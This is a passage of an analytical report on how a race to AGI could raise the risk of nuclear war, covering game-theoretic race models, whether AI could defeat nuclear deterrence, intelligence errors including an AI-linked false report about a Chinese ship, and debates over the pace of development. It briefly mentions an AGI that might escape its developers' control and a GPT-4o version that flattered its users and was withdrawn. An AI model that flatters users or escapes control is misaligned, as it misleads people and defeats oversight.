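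A second version has more bearing on when risk would be highest. In this version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries get smaller returns from ordinary AI. Restraint can then be stable even if being first is worth more than the shared loss, as long as restraint yields more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose accelerating would bring a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, and restraint yields 0.2 more in every round before that. Restraint is then stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below about 17 percent. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant. If it rose as the technology improved, an agreement that had held for years could break down shortly before AGI arrived.

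Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by starting later, when the race is already under way. Two identical players decide when to deploy an AGI that might escape control. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but a disaster would hurt both players equally, whoever had caused it. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of a disaster and I the cost of investment. If the loser gets no share of the prize,

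payoff from deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from waiting = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it has no effect on the choice. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever πV is larger than I. Suppose π is 0.5, D is 100 and I is 10. Each player will deploy if the prize is worth more than 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the gap between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20.

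Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and the payoff from waiting is roughly zero. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The severity of a nuclear war again affects the decision, and the worse the war would be, the stronger the deterrent. With the same numbers, the prize has to be worth 120 to justify a strike. If the chance of a successful strike falls to 0.05, the prize has to be worth 2,100.

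The contrast depends on the assumption that a player who waits in the AGI race is certain its rival will deploy at once, with an equally dangerous system. If waiting gave both sides time to make their systems safer, or if the rival might also wait, the disaster terms would no longer cancel. Tan does not show that real governments would deploy at once if a rival waited. Tan also assumes a winner-takes-all prize, and acknowledges that real countries may not be equally exposed to a disaster.

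The suicide region also concerns the release of unsafe AI, whereas a state deciding whether to attack a rival is closer to Tan's nuclear standoff, because an attack would bring retaliation. The model therefore doesn't show that an AGI race would make governments indifferent to nuclear war, but it suggests that expecting to lose the race might. If leaders thought their rival was about to win and so valued waiting at −50, the prize needed to justify a strike with an even chance of success would fall from 120 to 20. The loss from waiting would cancel out the expected damage from retaliation, which is also 50.

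Tan also considers what happens if each side can reliably monitor the other. Monitoring calms the race while AGI is distant, but it may cause a sprint at the end, when the lagging side learns that its rival is close and deploys an unsafe system in self-defence. Like the repeated game, this suggests that danger rises late. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize, which removes the reason to deploy first if the shares are equal. But the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining overwhelming power, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

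*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, is the most relevant of the three papers to war because states in its model can attack each other. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition sharpens the competition and makes the situation less stable. The outlook improves only when Root includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, which could give them a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation.

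In any prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, so the mutual sabotage follows from the assumption that sabotage is each side's best choice. Wonder weapons are also an assumption. Repetition makes Root's race less stable, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can help sustain restraint. These models can show what would follow if leaders saw the prize in a certain way, but they are not evidence that any government sees it that way, or that AGI could deliver such a prize against a nuclear-armed rival.

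## Whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate

Fear of subjugation could make leaders accept a large risk of nuclear war, but a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is very hard to subjugate. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this matters more than which country builds AGI first. They write that if deterrence holds, the loser of the race could still defend its own territory but would give up much of its power abroad, because the winner could expect to win proxy wars. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex land.

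Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces without significant losses. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could miss some targets without risking nuclear retaliation.

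*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race partly because AI might undermine deterrence.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say an attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles that survive. They think AI could help with each of these and still leave the rival able to retaliate.

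### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining clues that reveal little on their own, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the local magnetic field and slight wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a hypothetical dense constellation of satellites that would use radar to look for wakes and lasers to look for submarines, while underwater drones followed whatever the satellites found.

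The defender can jam or sabotage these sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that a country could even put its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal, if it feared they could no longer hide in the ocean. An attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, though that forecast is less reassuring if AI can do decades of research in a few years.

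Mobile launchers are more exposed. AI is well suited to spotting trucks in satellite images, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more data than its analysts can examine. The attacker may not need an exact position, because in most public models it bombards the whole area where a launcher could be. That area grows with the square of the distance the truck could have driven since it was last sighted, so an attacker with more recent sightings would need far fewer warheads.

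The same geometry helps the defender. A truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large, or a somewhat smaller one if it has to stay on roads. Netting, tunnels, decoys and short moves at night also help, and none requires advanced AI. In a crisis the defender could attack the satellites themselves, although that would be provocative.

### Disabling command and communications

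The American system for controlling nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could knock out such a system very quickly. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down the military of a country without superintelligence.

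A cyberattack would mostly delay retaliation. As Fearon points out, the target would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. The attacker would also probably need access to the network for a long time beforehand, and if the target discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

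Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

An American missile defence would have less than 30 minutes to detect a Russian or Chinese attack and destroy perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to help, and thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent. A country can absorb the three missiles that get through at that rate if their warheads are conventional, but if they are nuclear, they could destroy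 three cities. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Attackers have usually had the advantage over missile defences because decoys and extra missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts that costs will fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. This would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than both.

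Even a tenfold cost reduction is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this: a device satellites use to measure their orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. A leading state might also be able to afford an unfavourable cost-exchange ratio if its economy grew by tens of percent a year, which Aschenbrenner thinks plausible.

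### Fearon's argument from complexity

Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike rest on how many things would have to go right, rather than on any one of these obstacles. Hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same moment would take thousands of steps, each of which could fail. If an attack had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each was 99.9 percent reliable, its chance of success would be 37 percent. If each step was 99 percent reliable, the chance would fall to about one in 23,000.

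A real plan would leave room for some failures, since an attacker can aim two missiles at the same silo. But the attacker would not know which of those two figures was more accurate, because it could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Simulations would rest on assumptions about the rival's forces, and the rival has good reason to conceal those forces.

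The defender can also deliberately make its forces harder to target. It can use decoys to multiply the number of apparent targets, and it can make its plans unpredictable by leaving some choices to chance. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can work out the route before the order goes out. But random movement would not hide a submarine that the attacker was already following.

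If all this failed, the defender could still use other means of delivery. Fearon mentions smuggled devices and weapons hidden in advance on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia already has a programme of this kind, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Deterrence under uncertainty*. By Fearon's summary, he argues that results in theoretical computer science rule out the sensor fusion that a disarming strike would need, however good the computer. Sensor fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture, which requires working out which reports refer to the same object. If two satellite passes each show the same 20 similar trucks, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match one set with the other. A third pass squares that number. Good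 software doesn't check every possibility, and matching two sets is easy, but nobody has found a fast method that always gives the best match for three or more.

Results like this concern exact answers in the worst case. An attacker might need only a good approximation, especially if it could spare several warheads for each doubtful target. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but hesitates to go that far. The argument's strength is that a defender can deliberately create hard cases. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book, Karadeniz (2025) says Geist expects states to keep escaping detection through movement, ambiguity and complicated surroundings. AI could help them do so. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's suggestion that AI may become a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy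 than at seeing through the enemy's deceptions.

### What a 95 percent success rate would leave

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of the interview, says that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave Russia or China able to inflict vast damage on the United States. The table uses an imaginary arsenal of 300 warheads, with one in each of 100 silos, one on each of 80 mobile launchers and 24 on each of five submarines, which gives the attacker 185 targets. It assumes that each target has the same, independent probability of being destroyed. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 90 percent of the warheads fired in reply.

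| Chance of destroying each target | Warheads left on average | Chance that none survives | Chance that none lands, with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 99% | 3 | 16% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 83% | 98% |

An attacker with a 95 percent success rate would almost never disarm this rival, and there is a 23 percent chance that at least one submarine would escape with all its warheads. The last column gives the sceptics less support, because it shows that a strike and a missile defence that would each be inadequate alone could together give an attacker a good chance of escaping retaliation. No country has a defence that stops 90 percent of a large attack, but someone who examines each obstacle separately could miss how much the obstacles depend on one another.

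Outcomes would not really be independent, because a flaw that hid one submarine from the attacker's sensors would probably hide the others too. This makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than the table suggests.

Many academics think a strike is pointless unless it destroys almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. The rival "damage limitation" view, which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so threatening an enemy's nuclear forces makes sense even if some would survive. An official who takes that view may find a strike that destroys 95 percent of those forces more attractive than the sceptics expect.

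### Leaders who gamble

Even if a disarming strike can never be certain to succeed, a leader who would accept an 80 percent chance might still consider one. On the last section's figures, a one-in-five risk of nuclear war could be worth running for a state that expected subjugation.

But the state able to try disarming its rival would be the one winning the AI race, which has the least reason to expect subjugation. The rival has more reason to fear subjugation but could not carry out such an attempt. The leading state would have a motive only if it believed that its lead was about to disappear or that its rival was about to attack, or if it wanted dominance enough to risk its own cities.

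According to Pimpale, the prospect of mass deaths might become a weaker restraint on a first strike. During the Cold War, planners expected fallout from even a perfect first strike to kill tens of millions of people. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with much smaller warheads, and Pimpale puts the possible death toll in the tens of thousands. Leaders who would never order a strike that killed tens of millions might be less certain to refuse one with that lower toll.

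Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but doesn't rule one out, and notes that people have argued about how much to fear reckless leaders since the nuclear age began. The sceptics' case therefore depends on how leaders behave as well as on technology. It seems right for most leaders, who can picture a nuclear war much more clearly than a lost AI race.

### A gap before countermeasures arrive

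Most countermeasures take time to build. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. A partial precedent is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Navy was at times good at this, as Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt, but Winter-Levy says the American advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

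A fast takeoff could open a wider gap, and a rival might not see all of it. The rival would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, but it might not notice if American software became much better at finding mobile launchers in the satellite images the United States already collects. Mobile launchers are therefore the forces most likely to become vulnerable without warning. Submarines are better protected against a sudden change, because finding them all would probably require a lot of new equipment.

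The attacker would need time too. Its armed forces would have to test the new technology and train for an attack that allows no mistakes, and the attacker would need factories to make the weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would run the factories, but the first factories would still take time to build, and a rival could use that time for netting, decoys and new patrol routes.

The threatened state may also have good AI of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that very advanced AI might give a country decisive superiority over a rival with today's systems, but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind.

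A gap of a few years therefore weakens the sceptical case, though in fewer situations than Aschenbrenner suggests. It matters most for a country that has a small arsenal or keeps it at low readiness, and that is slow to notice what has changed. Fearon is confident about states with well-protected forces, but not every nuclear state has them.

### Capabilities that nobody can foresee

Someone who expects superintelligence can accept all of this and reply that it covers only methods people have already thought of. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of switching off every nuclear weapon remotely. Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI may invent methods that are very hard to anticipate.

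Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a state protects its command system by disconnecting it from outside networks, the reply is that AGI could brainwash the system's operators. Fearon answers that in such a world, nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems. If AGI could do anything physics allows, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

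This is a good argument against using unlimited hypothetical powers to justify a race, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't find an unexpected way to disarm a rival. Fearon's stronger argument is that some limits apply to any intelligence. It cannot break the laws of physics or predict a coin toss without the relevant information, and it would still need people or machines to carry out its plans. Fearon accepts that these limits leave plenty of room for surprises. That possibility is a reason for doubt about the distant future, but a leader deciding whether to attack this year cannot base a plan on it.

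### False fear of a disarming strike

Fearon sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first. That fear can be mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state that believes it could lose its weapons has to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously.

Suppose a government receives a warning that has a probability p of being real. If it launches and the warning is false, it has started a nuclear war by mistake, at a cost of D. If it waits and the warning is real, it loses an extra amount G because some or all of its weapons are gone. Launching looks better than waiting when

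p > D / (D + G)

A government that fully trusts its submarines has a G of zero and can always wait. A government with a D of 50 and a G of 5 would launch only if it were more than 91 percent sure that the attack was real. If it then raised its estimate of G to 50 because it believed AI had made its whole arsenal vulnerable, it would launch if it were more than 50 percent sure. That belief would make the government far more dangerous even if the belief were wrong.

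Fear of losing the ability to retaliate also changes how states run their forces in ordinary times. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened state might let more people order a launch, which would raise the risk of an accident. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states that are less confident they could retaliate appear more likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation.

Pimpale expects the pressure to begin as soon as the major powers believe their deterrents may weaken, before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors. The danger would therefore arise during the approach window and last until the frightened state trusted its own forces again.

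## Uncertainty about how far a rival has got

A government can fear a rival that is nowhere near AGI. In the formula for extra hazard, such a mistake can raise both B, the chance that leaders think a rival is close to a decisive lead, and M, the risk from misread crises.

### How a false belief could form and spread

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs. AI is harder to assess because, as Sarah Kreps writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, meaningful progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses. But it looks much the same whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a better algorithm doesn't change the building. Published models are only a rough guide to a rival's progress, since a company may keep a stronger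 one for its own use.

An intelligence service therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a boast to investors, a large order for chips, or a group of researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Each has an innocent explanation. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects governments to assume the worst about their rivals' progress, partly because the same AI has both civilian and military uses. An analyst's guess can also reach a president without its caveats, and some of the people who repeat it will have their own motives, such as winning subsidies for their companies or bigger budgets for their armed forces.

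In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs eventually showed that the United States was ahead. Photographs could not settle a similar dispute about AI software. A country suspected of having a more advanced model could demonstrate its best known one, but it would struggle to prove that it had nothing better.

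### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, bad intelligence brought the United States close to using force against a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American armed forces, stating that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times,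 2026).

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to cause a clash, China would have had to respond with force, and the two governments would have had to keep escalating until one of them used nuclear weapons. If each step had a one-in-ten chance, the operation would have carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war. Those chances are guesses, but with them, the risk from one analyst's mistake would be a fifth of the 0.5 percent used earlier as an ordinary year's risk.

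American commanders were worried about the ship's cargo, not an AGI race, and a boarding party could have searched the hold to check. Nobody can search a rival's data centres like that, so a false belief about AGI might last for months. That would give both sceptical analysts more time to object and frightened leaders more time to act.

### When a false alarm is enough

Even careful leaders may act on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a state that chooses to cause a shift in power by paying for weapons that will be ready only later, whereas most theories of preventive war take such shifts as given. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails however large the shift would be, because the rival can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready and so the state never starts building them. If the rival might miss the investment, the state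 may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

A small loss of visibility can make a secret programme worth attempting. Suppose a state gains 4 if the programme succeeds and loses 3 if its rival discovers the programme and attacks. With a 60 percent chance of discovery, the programme's expected value is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so the state doesn't start it. With a 50 percent chance, the expected value is 0.5, so the state is tempted and its rival has good reason to be suspicious.

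Debs and Monteiro find that war becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the expected losses from attacking. They use this to explain why, in 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme, but not North Korea, which had one. Washington expected to defeat Iraq with few losses, whereas North Korea could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. They add that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders were less confident that their intelligence services would warn them in time, and treated a small chance of an Iraqi bomb almost as a certainty. Iraq let weapons inspectors back in, but their results were ambiguous, and Washington wanted conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed.

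The Iraq War is a disputed example of uncertainty about a rival's progress leading to war. William Spaniel argues that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. If Spaniel is right, better intelligence might not have prevented it.

Leaders can accept weaker evidence when the action they are considering is cheaper. Acting looks better than waiting when

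chance that the rival is close > expected cost of acting / loss avoided if the rival is close

The earlier example of a state that fears subjugation gives rough thresholds for how sure its leaders would have to be that their rival was close before they acted. A conventional strike with a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war had an expected loss of 10 and could be worth up to 13 to a state with an even chance of winning outright, so they would have to be 77 percent sure. Sabotage had an expected loss of 1 and caused a year's delay worth 1.8, so they would have to be 56 percent sure. A computer attack that caused the same delay, with only a 0.2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, would have an expected loss of 0.1, so they would have to be only 6 percent sure.

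Suppose an intelligence service has a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm in a year when the rival is close, and a 5 percent chance in a year when the rival is not. If it raises the alarm, how confident leaders should be that the rival is close depends on how likely they thought that was beforehand.

| Leaders' estimate before the alarm | Their estimate after it | Chance that the alarm is false | Most drastic action it would justify |
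|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 85% | Computer attack |
| 10% | 67% | 33% | Sabotage |
| 30% | 89% | 11% | Conventional strike |

A 5 percent annual chance of a false alarm about a rival's breakthrough amounts to a 26 percent chance of at least one over a six-year window. Such an alarm also becomes more dangerous as AGI seems nearer. Leaders who think AGI is decades away will probably ask for more evidence, while those who half expect a breakthrough may take the alarm as confirmation. This is a reason to expect the risk from misreading to rise during the approach window, even if intelligence services get no worse.

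The table somewhat overstates the danger of a conventional strike, which is worth 13 only if it might win the race outright. A strike that only delayed the rival by three years was worth 4.9, which would not justify an expected loss of 10 however sure leaders were of the rival's progress. False alarms about AGI are therefore more likely to cause hacking and sabotage than open attacks, at least among leaders who weigh the risks this way.

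Uncertainty can also prevent wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but standard models, which assume that states know how power will shift, predict too many wars. The thresholds above show one way uncertainty could prevent a war. Leaders who see only a 10 percent chance that their rival is close will not order a strike that requires a 77 percent chance, even if the rival is close. Better information would correct their estimate and might lead them to strike.

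The finding that perfect information keeps the peace may not apply to AI, because it depends on a threat of attack that makes the other side stop. A government can decide not to build a bomb, but it would find it much harder to call off AI research that its economy relies on. If it has nuclear weapons, it might also doubt that anyone would dare to attack.

### Kreps's case for speed

Kreps's argument for a faster and more visible approach to AGI begins with the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst and build up their own forces. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.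 AI complicates this further because private companies do much of the most advanced work, and a rival government could mistake their commercial decisions for national policy.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes the period of guesswork long enough to be worth shortening. The second is moderate transparency, in which governments and leading companies can see information such as test results, the scale of training runs and the computing power in use, while model designs and training data can stay secret.

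On those assumptions, a faster approach would leave fewer years in which somebody could make a fatal mistake. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what economic damage sanctions would do to their own side. Kreps suggests that AI could also make strategic thinking more alike, as critics often complain it does with writing and art. Kreps sees this as an advantage because governments whose simulations gave similar answers would be less likely to misjudge each other.

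The assumption about transparency is the weaker of the two. Kreps acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy and that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage. The hoped-for simulations have a similar problem, because a government that wants to look more determined than it is has a strong incentive to send misleading signals, which would distort the simulations just as they would mislead a human analyst. Kreps also accepts that AI systems could reinforce their users' mistaken assumptions if governments treated the output as neutral truth.

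### Brundage's case against it

Brundage thinks speed itself causes crises, because companies and countries that fear losing a race will cut corners. He points out that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do so. In 2025, companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods may explain some of the difference. But Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, and they were still releasing models with obvious ones, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which OpenAI had to withdraw.

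Poor security could also make rivals harder to assess. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers. A country whose models had been stolen might not know how much of its lead remained.

Two of the crises Brundage foresees are wars between states. One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems would react to one another faster than people could intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The other is a preventive attack on a rival that seems about to gain an intolerable advantage. He thinks the pressure to strike first, "even with incomplete information", could become overwhelming. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build military contacts, but the balance in AI might change within weeks or months.

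The evidence for corner-cutting comes mostly from companies releasing commercial products, and releasing a flattering chatbot is very different from handling a nuclear crisis. The false report about the Chinese ship is closer to what Brundage fears, because armed forces nearly acted on AI output that nobody had checked properly. But ordinary wartime haste could explain that mistake without any race to AGI.

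### What would decide between them

The two arguments depend partly on how much the yearly risk of nuclear war rises when AI progress speeds up. Suppose uncertainty about rivals adds 0.3 percentage points to that risk each year for 20 years, or 0.06 to the total hazard. Reaching transformative AI in five years instead would reduce that total only if the addition stayed below 1.2 points a year. Kreps's conclusion therefore requires that the added yearly risk less than quadruple when progress is four times as fast. Brundage gives no figure, but the argument that speed is too dangerous requires a larger increase. Nobody has measured this increase, and it may not be possible to measure it beforehand.

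The collection's editors think the answer depends on whether competition has the consequences Brundage expects and whether it makes transparency less likely. The effect on transparency should be easier to observe. If companies publish less about their models as competitors catch up, or if intelligence services disagree more widely about how far a rival has got, then faster development also makes rivals' progress harder to see, and Kreps's two conditions work against each other.

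Progress since 2025 counts more clearly against Kreps's dates than Brundage's. Kreps's range begins in 2040. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, which makes 15 years hard to defend as a minimum. However, Kreps's definition of AGI includes planning under strategic uncertainty, and success in mathematics and coding does not show that AI can do this. Brundage expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early. Brundage's larger prediction, about nearly all computer work by the end of 2027, has a year left, and AI still does much of that work worse than a skilled person.

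If Brundage's date is even roughly right, the period of guesswork that Kreps wanted to shorten will be short anyway. Going faster would then gain little, but Kreps's case for letting rivals see more of each other's progress would be stronger, because the rivals would have less time to correct a mistake.

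## Who would attack whom, and how it could turn nuclear

In a race to AGI, a state that is behind might launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from reaching AGI, and a state that is ahead might launch one to stop its rival from catching up. Which state is more likely to attack affects when the risk would be highest. It also affects how far the fighting might spread, because the two would have different weapons and different reasons to stop.

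### RAND's case that war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suppose that AGI would upset the balance of power and ask whether it could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists their four variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well each form of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using it, and how sure leaders are that a stronger rival would fight them or make extreme demands.

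The last of these can change the answer completely. In the earlier example, a state certain of subjugation, with an even chance of winning outright, would attack at any cost up to 13. If its leaders instead saw a one-in-four chance that a victorious rival would subjugate them, and otherwise expected to keep half of what was in dispute, that limit would fall to about 3.

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. But leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe both that defeat would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent it without a general war. The belief that a general war can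 be avoided is hard to hold when the target is a nuclear power.

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison about preventive attacks instead of preventive war, which is a weaker claim because an attack could be a cyberattack that might never lead to fighting. Even a low probability of war could add substantially to nuclear risk. If the chance of war were 1 percent a year and a fifth of such wars became nuclear, the added risk would be 0.2 percentage points a year, about three or four times the present nuclear risk between the United States and China.

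Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the race will cause a war only if leaders have a motive to use force and also decide that using it is a good idea. Hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them are rare, especially in the past 80 years. Mueller doesn't see why deterrence should work less well in quarrels over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. The claim about AGI, however, depends on that belief. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues are similarly calm about AI and war in general in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). RAND's summary says that its researchers see possible pathways to war but advise against losing sleep.

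Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is less reassuring. According to RAND's summary, he thinks uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is. He lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: irresistible military and cyber offence, defences that even a large nuclear attack could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate rival political systems. A rival that feared only the economic growth would probably have years to respond, while one that feared the new defences might think it had months.

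### Attacks by the state that is ahead

The winner of the race would be the more likely attacker, even though it has less to fear, because it would find an attack easier. Before AGI exists, an attacker has to risk a great deal on a forecast. Once one state has AGI, its leaders can see what the technology does and what they would lose by sharing it. They may also have better cyberweapons than anyone else, and their target would be a weaker programme. Delaying the rival might also be worth more to them if their own AI was improving quickly and every extra month widened their lead.

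Some attacks would therefore come after AGI had arrived but before the approach window had closed. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of the fourth year of a six-year window, and the race adds 2 percentage points of yearly risk before that and 4 afterwards. Half of the added risk would then fall in the last two years, and a government that relaxed when AGI arrived would do so just as the added yearly risk doubled.

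The finding compares the likelihood of attacks. It does not establish that the risk of nuclear war would rise in this way, because an attack by a monopolist could be more or less likely to turn nuclear. A precise cyberattack might slow a rival's programme without killing anyone. But a rival that already feared for its nuclear forces might interpret the same attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

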